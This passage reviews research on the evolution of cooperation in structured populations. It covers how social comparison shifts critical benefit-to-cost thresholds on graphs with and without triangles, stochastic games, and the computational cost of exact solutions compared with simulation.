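Recent papers keep the neutral process and change how payoffs affect fitness. In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), an individual's fitness depends on its own payoff plus λ times the average payoff of its neighbours. Higher payoffs to its neighbours therefore raise its fitness if λ is positive and lower it if λ is negative.

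Adding the neighbours' payoffs to the calculation above brings in walks of four steps. If λ is the same for everyone, the critical ratio on a regular graph becomes

[t2 + λ(t3 − t1)] / [(t3 − t1) + λ(t4 − t2)].

On a large regular graph without triangles this is (k + λ)/(1 + λ). Triangles raise t4 because they allow a walk to return after three steps. The table compares two large graphs with four neighbours per site, one without triangles and the other a ring on which each site is linked to the two nearest sites on either side.

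| λ | No triangles | Ring with triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 7 | 11.2 |

A positive λ lowers the threshold because a cooperator's gifts to its neighbours add to its own fitness. A negative λ raises it, and triangles strengthen both effects. This may partly explain results that Xiong and colleagues report for networks with an average of four neighbours. At λ = 0, random regular graphs had a slightly lower threshold than small-world networks, which have more triangles. At λ = 0.5 the small-world networks had the marginally lower threshold, and at λ = −0.5 theirs was clearly higher.

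On the triangle-free graph, the critical ratio grows without limit as λ falls towards −1. When λ is below −1, the condition reverses, and cooperation is favoured only if b/c is below a certain value. At λ = −5 and k = 4, that value is 1/4, so the benefit a cooperator gives its neighbours would have to be less than a quarter of its cost.

Even one person who makes such comparisons can shift the threshold. On networks with a few highly connected sites, the shift was roughly proportional to that person's number of neighbours. Xiong and colleagues also searched by computer for the values of λ, one per individual, that most favoured cooperation. The best patterns mixed different values but leaned towards positive ones.

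In a stochastic game, the players' choices can change which game they play next. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) finds critical ratios for such games on weighted networks. The calculation needs meeting times for three walks as well as two, so a network of 1,000 sites involves about 166 million triples of sites in addition to about 500,000 pairs.

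Wang and colleagues rank possible extensions by difficulty. The easiest is to apply a known condition to new networks. Adding a new payoff rule is harder, because it may require larger groups of walks, though it leaves the neutral process unchanged. Linear public goods games need only pairs of walks, because each payoff is a sum of separate individual contributions. Adding a new copying rule is hardest, because it changes the neutral process and so requires deriving the condition again.

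### The cost of exact answers

For the donation game, the number of unknowns grows as N². Standard elimination therefore takes on the order of N⁶ steps, so doubling the population multiplies the work by 64. At arbitrary selection strength, no algorithm can solve the problem in a time that grows no faster than a power of N unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

According to Wang and colleagues, a laptop does not have enough memory for populations of around 1,000, and the largest exact case in the literature has about 5,000 sites. The memory limit depends on the method. A full table of coefficients for 1,000 sites would fill about two terabytes, but nearly all its entries are zero when sites have few neighbours. By storing only the non-zero entries and accepting a small error, Allen and colleagues used a 2011 laptop to solve networks averaging four neighbours per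 site, taking 12 seconds for 1,000 sites and 120 seconds for 2,000. The smaller co-author network took almost seven times as long as the Framingham network, probably because its equations are very sensitive to small errors.

By contrast, a laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 400 × 400 sites. Simulation also works at any selection strength and for mechanisms that no one can yet analyse. Wang and colleagues note that the theory describes local arrangements of types but misses large patterns in space and time. They recommend using theory to identify which models have predictable outcomes and simulation to study the rest.

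The two methods are not interchangeable. A lone cooperator on a 400 × 400 lattice has a neutral fixation probability of 1 in 160,000. Estimating this by simulation to within 1 per cent would take about 1.6 billion runs, and weak selection may change it by less than 1 per cent. Simulations of large lattices usually start with many cooperators and record how many remain, which does not measure the fixation probability of a single cooperator. For the donation game on this lattice, the formula for regular graphs gives the threshold directly, as 4.0002, so no large computation is needed.

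The remaining limit is the size of w. Allen and colleagues tested their thresholds on several irregular networks of 100 sites, with w = 0.025, c = 1 and 500,000 runs per point, and found them highly accurate. N × w was 2.5 in those tests, so selection and drift were of similar strength. On the Framingham network, the same w would make N × w about 130. The tests on 100 sites do not show that the threshold of 7.96 would hold there, but a simulation at that strength could test this.
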